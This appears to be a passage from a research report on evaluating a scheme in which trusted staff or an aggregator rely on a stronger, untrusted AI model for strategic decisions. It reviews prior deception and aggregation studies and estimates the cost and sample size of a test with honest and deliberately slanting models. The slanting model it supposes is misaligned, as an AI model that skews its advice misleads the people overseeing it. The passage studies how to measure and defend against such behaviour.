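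None of these studies combined an untrusted model, a trusted aggregator and a strategic question. Their models were all trying to answer correctly. Li and colleagues used an aggregator weaker than the models it relied on, but they tested it on mathematics and code. Bosse and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues, studied predictions about real events, not decisions about what to do.

Experiments described earlier cover other parts of the combination. Ought had people judge an expert's arguments for false claims, but the claims were about film reviews. Zhang and colleagues had a strong model deceive a weaker one, but on exam questions. The studies of people working with AI used a human as the aggregator, usually with an AI that had no reason to mislead them.

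A direct test would take a lot of human time. At FutureSearch, an expert took an average of 13 minutes to establish how a question had resolved, even with AI help. At that rate, 500 questions would take about 108 hours. AI agents can do most of this work, since they made only four errors on the 100 questions the expert checked.

Five hundred questions would still give a rough answer. The 94.4 per cent figure implies that the improvement of 0.009 had a standard error of about 0.006. If the office measured the scheme's gain over its staff with the same precision, its estimate would be 0.030, plus or minus about 0.011. Even if it knew the strong model's advantage exactly, retained value could be between about 40 and 90 per cent. Narrowing that range to 10 percentage points either way would take about 3,000 questions.

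People would have to work on each of those questions alone, with an honest model, and with a slanting one. Each version would need different people, because anyone who repeated a question would remember it. At two hours per attempt, the test would take 18,000 hours, or more than ten years of one person's work. A weaker model could replace the people at much lower cost, but the test would then measure that model's judgment instead of theirs.

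The office could save time by using only questions on which the staff's answers differ widely from the strong model's, since the scheme can't gain much where they agree. The measured retained value would then apply only to such questions. The laboratory question may well be one of these, if the director doubts that the office can find enough staff and the model's answer expresses no such doubt.
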